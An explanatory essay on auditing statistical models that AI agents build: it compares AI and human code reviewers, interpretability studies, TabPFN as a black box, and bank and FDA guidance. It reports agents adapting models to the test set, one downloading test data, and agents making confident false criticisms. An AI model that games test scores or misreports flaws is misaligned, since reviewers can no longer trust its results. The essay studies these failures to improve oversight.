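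The Michigan figures also have weaknesses. The researchers used an AI to match points. They checked its matches in 20 projects and judged 75% of them clear and 7% wrong, but they report no such check of the points it left unmatched. They also verified only a selection of the agents' new criticisms, so nobody knows how many of the rest were real faults.

Many of the faults that only the agents raised were in code that ran without error messages. In one disease model, a variable that should have counted new infections counted recoveries. Some projects loaded their data in reverse order. Others computed a benchmark likelihood on simulated data instead of the real data, which made the benchmark meaningless.

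One case shows both the value of the agents and the trouble they can cause. The project modelled a disease whose survivors slowly lose their immunity, so in each time step some recovered people become susceptible again. These two lines of code handle that step:

```
dN_RS = rbinom(I, 1-exp(-mu_RS*dt))
R += dN_PR + dN_IR
```

In the first line, `dN_RS` is the number of people who lose their immunity. The project's formula draws them from the recovered, `R`, but the code draws them from the infected, `I`. The second line adds the newly recovered to `R` but doesn't subtract those who have just lost immunity.

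Suppose 600 people have recovered, 100 are infected, another 20 recover during this step, and the chance of losing immunity is 1%. The table shows the average changes, excluding new infections.

| Version of the code | Susceptible | Recovered | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +6 | +14 | 0 |
| As submitted | +1 | +20 | +1 |
| Only the letter `I` corrected | +6 | +20 | +6 |
| Letter corrected, with one agent's new second line | +6 | −26 | −40 |

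The human reviewers missed the wrong letter, which all four agents caught. Two agents also explained the missing subtraction. Another proposed correcting only the letter, which would make the population grow faster than before. The agent that wrote its own instructions suggested `R -= dN_RS + dN_PR + dN_IR`, which removes people from the recovered group when they recover.

The code was readable enough that anyone who compares the first line with the formula can see the mistake. But Lee and colleagues note that human reviewers typically don't read and run source code, even when they have it.

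The human reviewers did better on other matters, listing 271 issues that none of the agents raised. About half concerned the argument, the writing or the figures. Another 77 concerned the meaning of a statistical result. In 40, the reviewers proposed a structural change that would fix a failing model, and in 15 they drew on knowledge of the subject or the data.

For example, one project plotted how well the model could fit at each value of a single parameter, and the curve was flat. The report suggested convergence problems or a nonlinear likelihood. A reviewer replied that the fit can converge perfectly and still give a flat curve if changes in another parameter compensate. In that case, the data can't determine the parameter's value, and more computing won't help. A reviewer of AutoStan's regression model needs similar judgement to see why the outlier scale failed at iteration 10.

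### Understanding a model without correcting it

A person can read and understand a model and still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same prediction for each apartment, but only some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

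This model ignores the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone add $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its bad price than people who could not. Yet those who saw a version with only two features understood the model best, as measured by how well they could guess its predictions.

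The effect was weaker for a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the effect disappeared even for the apartment with three bathrooms. It came back in the fourth experiment, which showed the model from the start, but a message about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms almost removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a display full of numbers distracts people from an apartment's unusual features.

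These participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults when they designed the experiments. They saw from the visible coefficients that the model put too much weight on bathrooms, and they chose apartments that would expose this. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

A reviewer who searches a Stan program for cases where it fails is in the researchers' position, while one who reads it to confirm that it makes sense is closer to the participants.

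Later studies have tested the idea on other tasks, with mixed results. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski et al., 2024) controlled for people's prior beliefs and found that interpretable models can cause more overreliance than a black box. The amount of overreliance differed even between models that seemed equally easy to interpret. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson, in which more transparent computer-aided detection led to worse decisions in a visual search task.

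By contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that transparency helped people mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their accuracy on individual events was 18% better on average with transparent assistance than with black-box assistance, and about 30% better when they used the AI for quality control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people with a transparent model made slightly smaller errors (108.75 compared with 115.90), but the main analysis found no significant difference.

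Together, these studies don't support a general rule that transparency helps or harms. The third apartment experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to form an opinion before seeing the model. A reviewer of the football program could write down how much they expect home advantage to vary between teams before looking at the agent's estimates.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The amount of material partly explains the poor result in the DiscoveryAgent study. Such systems can produce tens of thousands of lines of code, and an hour is enough to sample them but not to read them all. Length is less of a problem for AutoStan, but a short program can still take a long time to check. Gelman spent many hours finding one missing index in a mixture model of about 25 lines.

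Careful readers can also trust names too much. In one of the Michigan projects, students extended a disease model to include immigration. Their code defines a new process with an `immigration_rate`, updates the list of parameters and sets new values for them. But it never rebuilds the model, so the fitting almost certainly used the old version without immigration. Their report then compared the results as if they came from two different models.

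Only the agent without a checklist noticed this, and Lee and colleagues confirmed it by inspecting the code. AutoStan's script compiles the program for every evaluation, which should prevent this mistake. But an agent could still declare a parameter called `home_advantage`, give it a sensible prior and leave it out of the likelihood. A reader who only checks whether the model includes home advantage would see the name and miss the omission.

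Reviewers can't detect other errors without information from outside the files. The data in a Michigan project on COVID-19 in Georgia showed a sudden jump in cases. One reviewer searched the news and found that about 12,000 of the cases reported that day came from a single facility near Atlanta that was catching up on its reporting. A model that treats the jump as a burst of infections can be wrong even if its code is correct.

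People who have the relevant knowledge may not think to use it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of sales data by a Llama model. The participants saw a plain-language description of the method and results, but no code. Virk and Liu had corrected the descriptions where they didn't match the code. They warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

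All the participants, who were marketing professionals, missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and no flaw was obvious to everyone. When the task was to explain sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object. When the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into clear steps. Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps noticed the problem with the price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were small, so it's hard to say which format is better.

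The participants were better at objecting to what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of people checking flawed AI reasoning, also found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to detect fewer errors (correlation −0.45), although this doesn't show which caused which.

This is a particular problem with AutoStan's notes. They explain each change the agent makes, but they are unlikely to mention a model it never considered. The same agent also writes both the notes and the program, so a mistaken idea about the data is likely to appear in both. Agreement between a note and the code is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

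Someone reviewing an AutoStan model of real data also lacks the true answer. Dürr, an expert, had the program, the log and the process that generated the simulated data, but still mistook test-set adaptation for insight in at least one place, counting spurious group-specific variances as structure that the agent had found.

None of the studies above measures how often this happens. The closest test would be to give reviewers a set of edits to probabilistic programs, some real improvements and some lucky, and count how many they classify correctly. This would be easy to score with simulated data.

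### What AI help repairs and what it adds

AI help is most useful for searching and for checking code against a description. People found more planted errors with AI help in the DiscoveryAgent study, and in the Michigan projects AI caught the wrong letter that the students had missed.

It also makes follow-up analyses more practical. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had reported that a certain class of genes was rich in drug targets. Queen and colleagues used audit agents to repeat the analysis with one fixed definition of a drug target and to adjust for how thoroughly the databases describe each gene. A reviewer could do this by hand, but few would have the time. The association became weaker and held up only for small-molecule drugs.

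In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Kim and colleagues attribute most of these errors to a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long or separate files, and exaggerating minor issues.

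An incorrect criticism can sound expert. One Michigan project ranked several models of a time series by their likelihoods, and two of the agents rightly objected to the comparison. The agent with the course notes correctly pointed out that one model, unlike the others, had been fitted to data with the mean removed, and that its software reported likelihoods in a non-standard form. The agent that wrote its own instructions objected that likelihoods are comparable only between models with a similar observation structure. That is false, since any two models can be compared if they give proper densities for the same data on the same scale. The agent had apparently written this rule for itself during an earlier review. A reviewer who accepted the rule would reject many valid comparisons, including AutoStan's comparison of normal and Student-t likelihoods.

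Instructions also change what an agent notices. The agent with the course notes flagged a missing comparison with a simpler model in about 13 of the 16 projects from one term, and the agent without a checklist never did. But only the agent without a checklist noticed the missing immigration model. A reviewer who can run both kinds of check probably should.

Adding AI reviewers brings diminishing returns. Two reviewers who each catch half the faults in a program will together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same faults. When Kim and colleagues compared reviewers in pairs, the criticisms overlapped by 21.0% for two AI reviewers and by 3.1% for two humans, although the AI models came from three different companies.

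The overlap may be even larger when a model checks its own work. If the model has learned something false about mixtures, for example, it may write the error and later approve it. The Michigan agents used the same model as AutoStan, Sonnet 4.6, but they reviewed students' code, so their results don't show how well the model would find mistakes in a Stan program it had written.

The worst arrangement is probably one in which the reviewer sends the program to a second model and passes on its verdict. The protocol then appears to include a human check, although no person has checked the program. Automated auditors are too unreliable to replace that check. The one Luo and colleagues tested missed a third of the projects that had selected models by test score.

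People get more from these tools when they question the answers. In one session of the DiscoveryAgent study, the audit agent reported a numerical error in the paper. The participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number, and the agent withdrew the claim because it had confused two quantities. In another session, a participant asked the agent to audit the methods. It found that the paper and the code differed on numerical precision and showed where, so the participant could include the finding with evidence.

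A reviewer can therefore ask an AI for objections that come with something to check, such as a line number, a simulated dataset on which the program fails, or a small calculation. A minute of arithmetic is enough to reject the bad repair to the disease model, because it makes 40 people disappear. An AI reviewer with only the program and the search log can't similarly show whether the Student-t in AutoStan's grouped data is real or spurious, but it could write the script that scores both versions on fresh data.

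## How auditing a black-box model compares

A script that scores two models on fresh data needs only their predictions, so it works just as well when nobody can read the models. This matters because Dürr claims, in part, that black-box methods lack the advantage of readable code.

### What can be opaque

"Black box" can refer to the fitted model, to the code that produced it, or to the search that chose it. A system can be open in one of these respects and closed in another.

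In AutoStan, the fitted model and its code are almost the same thing, because the Stan program defines the model and fitting only adds posterior draws for named parameters such as `omega`. The fitted model differs much more from its code when an agent trains some other kind of model, such as the protein model that Queen and colleagues built with DiscoveryAgent and a scientist's guidance. That model uses LightGBM, software that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take 98 features, including the chemical changes a mutation causes, comparisons with related proteins, and scores from ESM-2, a large neural network for protein sequences. Some of the structural features come from another neural network. A reviewer can read how the code calculates each feature, but can't see from the trees why a particular mutation got a low score.

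Automated machine learning software usually produces models that are even harder to read. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe one such tool, AutoGluon, which tunes many models and combines them in a stacked ensemble, where some models take the predictions of others as input. Their own system, TabPFN, is a neural network for tables of data and the black box that Dürr compares with AutoStan. The version Dürr used has about 11 million weights for regression. Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the current network has 220 million. The company publishes the weights of the standard model but keeps the workings of its most accurate variant, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, secret.

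| System | Fitted model | Code | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoStan | Readable | Readable | Scores and notes in a log |
| TabPFN, standard versions | Opaque | Public | Developers tuned it on other datasets |
| AutoGluon | Opaque | Public | A fixed procedure that others can rerun |
| DiscoveryAgent's protein model | Opaque | Readable | Full record of each task |
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Opaque | Secret | Secret |

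Public code is useful even when the model is opaque. For example, TabPFN averages eight forecasts for each regression problem. Dürr attributes the averaging to the network's sensitivity to the order of the training examples. Hollmann and colleagues say instead that the eight runs differ in how they preprocess the data and order the columns. A reviewer can resolve this disagreement by reading the software, without interpreting the network's weights.

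### How TabPFN predicts

TabPFN is a neural network trained on about 130 million artificial datasets. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, generated a table from it, and hid some of the values in one column. TabPFN had to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table, and training adjusted its weights so that it assigned higher probability to the correct values. Training took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

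To use TabPFN, an analyst gives it a real training table and the predictors of the new cases. The weights no longer change. In a single pass, the network returns a histogram of probabilities over several thousand narrow bins for each new case.

The theory behind this is Bayesian. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting when such networks fail, gives the distribution that they approximate:

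$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $x$ holds the predictors of a new case, and $\theta$ is the unknown process behind the data. The right-hand side averages the forecasts of all possible processes, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Stan approximates this average by drawing values of $\theta$. TabPFN estimates the left-hand side directly. Because the log score is strictly proper, the network minimizes its average surprise in training by forecasting exactly this distribution.

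Suppose someone trained a similar network only on simulated couriers, with paces drawn from a Normal(3, 1) distribution and the same 2-minute noise. Given the two observed trips, it should forecast a 3 km trip with a mean of about 12.5 minutes and a variance of about 5.5, as the Stan program does. But a reader would find no number in the network for the courier's pace.

### The score comparison

Dürr ran TabPFN on the large regression dataset and on a smaller one from the same process.

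| | Large dataset | Small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 500 | 68 |
| Test points | 200 | 30 |
| AutoStan's best NLPD | 1.2256 | 1.1244 |
| TabPFN's NLPD | 1.2501 | 1.1202 |
| Total difference | 4.9 nats in favour of AutoStan | 0.13 nats in favour of TabPFN |
| Models AutoStan scored | 15 | 9 |
| Models that beat TabPFN | 5 | 0 |

The result on the small dataset is a tie, as Dürr says. By Vehtari's rule of thumb, a difference below 4 nats is small. The lead on the large dataset is just above that, and Dürr gives no standard error for it.

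The comparison also favors AutoStan, because the readable model had more chance to adapt to the test set than the black box did. AutoStan's figure is the best of 15 scores on that test set, while the paper describes a single configuration of TabPFN and no search. AutoStan's first nine models all scored worse than TabPFN. The agent overtook it at iteration 9 by fixing the outlier scale at 10.

Much of the lead may still be real, because AutoStan's final model is close in form to the true process. Dürr's plots show that TabPFN follows the curve well but makes its intervals too wide across the whole range, apparently because of the outliers. Dürr wrote the simulator, so he could score both models on 10,000 new points to see how much of the lead was luck.

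The comparison is also out of date. Dürr used TabPFN 2.2.1, and the current version ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, a test of complete forecast distributions. Dürr reports no TabPFN scores for the grouped data or the football matches.

### Audit tasks that come out about equal

Checking that the density is valid takes no less work for a readable model than for a black-box one. For TabPFN, Dürr took the probability of an interval 0.04 wide around each test response and divided it by 0.04. This is the density of a slightly blurred forecast, and it always integrates to 1. Dürr had to get that calculation right only once. In AutoStan, the agent can rewrite the scoring lines at every iteration, so a reviewer has to check them for each model. A reviewer can check either model's density by summing it over a fine grid of possible responses.

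Leakage depends mainly on what data a model receives. A reviewer can search a Stan program for every use of the test responses, but TabPFN never receives them, so there is nothing to search for. The network also lets each test case draw on the training data but not on other test cases. A reviewer can confirm this by changing one test case and checking that the other predictions stay the same. Because the network was trained on artificial data, it can't have memorized the Bundesliga results that AutoStan's language model may have seen. For agents that build whole pipelines, the record of what they did matters more than the code or the model, as the download of test data in the DiscoveryAgent project showed.

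To judge adaptation by selection, a reviewer of either kind of model needs to know how many versions someone tried and should preferably have fresh data. The readable model has a small advantage because the reviewer can examine the posterior of each added parameter. But a single run of TabPFN with default settings involves no selection to correct for. The software that Hollmann and colleagues use to build an ensemble of TabPFN models does select among candidates. It compares them on held-back parts of the training data and redraws the split after each full pass. This is a form of the rotation that Dürr recommends for AutoStan, and it leaves the final test set unused.

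An auditor can check calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If TabPFN's 90% intervals were well calibrated, about 180 of the 200 test responses would fall inside them, with a standard deviation of about 4. Dürr calls the intervals too wide based on a plot, but counting the responses that fall inside them would be better evidence. The same check works for the Stan model.

The black box even has an advantage in tests that need many repetitions. TabPFN averaged 4.8 seconds per regression dataset in Hollmann and colleagues' benchmark, so a reviewer could try it on 1,000 simulated datasets in about 80 minutes. The same test would take about five weeks at the speed of AutoStan's slowest fits.

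However, such tests detect only the faults they measure. Hollmann and colleagues added outliers to their benchmark data and found that TabPFN handled them at least as well as other methods did. But their main regression metrics assess the predicted value, so they would not detect prediction intervals that are too wide.

### Where readable code helps

The clearest advantage of readable code is that a reviewer can see its assumptions. AutoStan's regression program shows exactly how it treats outliers. TabPFN makes assumptions about outliers too, but they are spread across millions of artificial datasets and the weights learned from them. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ties the network's uncertainty closely to the design of those datasets. A reviewer can read a description of that design, but it doesn't show what the network assumes about a particular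 table.

Hollmann and colleagues offer SHAP values as a way to interpret TabPFN. These values divide each prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. With a single feature, as in Dürr's regression data, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so the reviewer would learn nothing from it about how the network handles outliers.

Readable models also make it easier to find the cause of a bad forecast. In Stan, the sampler's diagnostics help separate a faulty computation from a poor model. With TabPFN, a forecast may be bad because the artificial datasets used for training didn't resemble the real one, or because the network approximates the right answer badly, and the forecast looks the same either way. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies TabPFN to scientific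 simulators, makes a similar point about the match between training data and simulator, and uses empirical tests of each task.

Readable code can give a bigger advantage in checking how a model responds to changed inputs when the model has many of them. A reader can see from AutoStan's noise formula that the model can't be trusted beyond the data. With only one predictor, a plot of TabPFN's forecasts beyond the data would reveal a similar fault almost as quickly. But the protein model has 98 features, too many for a plot to cover their combinations. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value per feature would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$ predictions. Readers can still work through a formula with many inputs if its structure is simple.

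Developers can at least test a black box on some of the changes that matter. Prior Labs describes a benchmark in which the test cases come from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. The best earlier networks of this kind did worse on it than well-tuned conventional models. The company reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these conventional models on datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

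Readable code helps most when someone has to correct a wrong assumption. Suppose a faulty sensor, since replaced, caused the outliers in the regression data. The analyst can keep the mixture for fitting the old data and remove the outlier component from the forecasts. This edit would also improve the score on Dürr's test set, which has no outliers.

A TabPFN user could delete the 30 or so outliers from the training table, which would probably narrow the intervals. But some corrections can't be made by editing the data. A football analyst who doubts that teams differ in home advantage can remove the terms that let it vary by team from the Stan program. TabPFN has no such terms, so the analyst would have to design new artificial data and train the network further to build in that assumption.

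### Reading or testing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that for data with meaningful columns, careful analysts can usually find an interpretable model that predicts about as well as a black box, because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also argues that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, but if the match is imperfect, people can't be sure that the explanation holds for the case they care about.

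This argument is stronger for rare cases. Suppose a model fails badly in a situation that affects 1% of people. A test on 200 fresh cases has a 13% chance of including none of them, and if it includes two or three, the failures may be hard to notice in an average. Someone who reads the model could find the fault before it harms anybody.

Defenders of black-box models reply that reading code is an unreliable way to find faults, and that most users mainly need good predictions. A score on fresh data reflects every error that affects predictions on that data, including errors no reviewer thought to look for. Reviewers often miss errors in readable code, and a sensible-looking formula can make them overconfident. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because patients' recoveries were better evidence than the theories. On this view, a black box that has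 passed a large test on fresh data deserves more trust than a readable model that has only passed a review.

AutoStan's results fit Rudin's argument, since its readable models lost little or no accuracy. But Dürr simulated the data from a short formula, which gave a readable model a good chance of being right. Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN predicted better on average than linear models and boosted trees on the 57 real datasets in their main benchmark. They didn't compare it with models that a statistician had built for each dataset, so their results don't refute Rudin's argument.

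The disagreement is largely about how closely future cases will resemble the test cases. For next week's deliveries in the same city, a fresh test of a few thousand trips would be more convincing than any reading of the courier model. If the company switches to bicycles, the old test loses much of its value, but the dispatcher can still read the model and see that the prior on pace has to change.

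A black-box model can also help audit a readable one. After iteration 5 of the regression run, AutoStan's best model was 7 nats behind TabPFN on the test set. A gap of that size would have suggested that the Stan program had missed something in the data, which turned out to be a separate group of outliers. It's best to make this comparison on validation data, so that the test set stays unused.

### What bank validators examine

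US bank regulators ask for both reading and testing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and banks won't face criticism from supervisors merely for not following it. It divides validation into three parts:

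- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and testing during development.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Readable code would help most with assessing conceptual soundness. A validator could challenge the fixed outlier scale of 10 or ask why the noise follows a cubic. The guidance also asks validators to judge the quality and extent of the evidence from development, so they would need AutoStan's search log as well as the final program. Outcomes analysis and monitoring depend on new data, so they are much the same for a Stan model and for TabPFN.

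The agencies don't require a readable model. They say that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They also accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expect the bank to understand the product's design and test its performance. A bank could do much of this for the standard version of TabPFN. Doing so would be harder for the Thinking variant, because Prior Labs deliberately leaves that variant's implementation out of the technical report.

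The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it seems not to cover AutoStan's agent, though it seems to cover the Stan model that the agent writes as an ordinary statistical model. TabPFN is harder to classify because Hollmann and colleagues call it a "generative transformer-based foundation model", since it can also produce artificial data, but a bank would mostly use it for the same job as a regression.

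### What the FDA asks of Bayesian trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks more specific questions. Its January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, makes nonbinding recommendations, mainly for trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, summarizes the message for companies as explicit success criteria, carefully justified priors, an advance evaluation of how the design performs, and transparent computation.

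Much of what the FDA asks for is already in a Stan program or the sampler's output. The agency wants the exact prior and likelihood, documented code, software versions, random seeds and convergence diagnostics. It also asks companies to report how much the prior influences the result, for example as the number of patients who would provide the same information. In the courier model, the prior on pace provides as much information as one 2 km trip.

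Companies should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. In Stan, this often means changing one number. Doubling the standard deviation of the courier's prior moves the estimated pace from 4.17 to 4.33 minutes per kilometre. TabPFN's prior is built into its weights, so a comparable check would require training another network. The FDA's usual criterion for success is a high posterior probability that a treatment effect exceeds some threshold, and TabPFN doesn't return a posterior for that effect.

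Other requests concern how the whole procedure performs. When a Bayesian design has to limit false positives in the traditional way, the company typically simulates many trials of an ineffective drug and checks that at most 2.5% succeed. This tests the procedure's results, and readable code mainly helps the FDA verify and repeat the simulation.

Of the FDA's requirements, planning is the hardest for AutoStan to meet. The FDA says companies should specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, before the results exist. AutoStan's agent sometimes chooses priors after looking at the training data, and it changes the model whenever the score improves. A company could let an agent develop a model on earlier trials, then freeze it and write it into the protocol for the next one. But the FDA warns that reanalysing completed studies can introduce bias by overfitting to results that were high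 by chance. Reviewers would also need the dated protocol, because they can't tell from a Stan program whether someone wrote it before or after seeing the trial's results.
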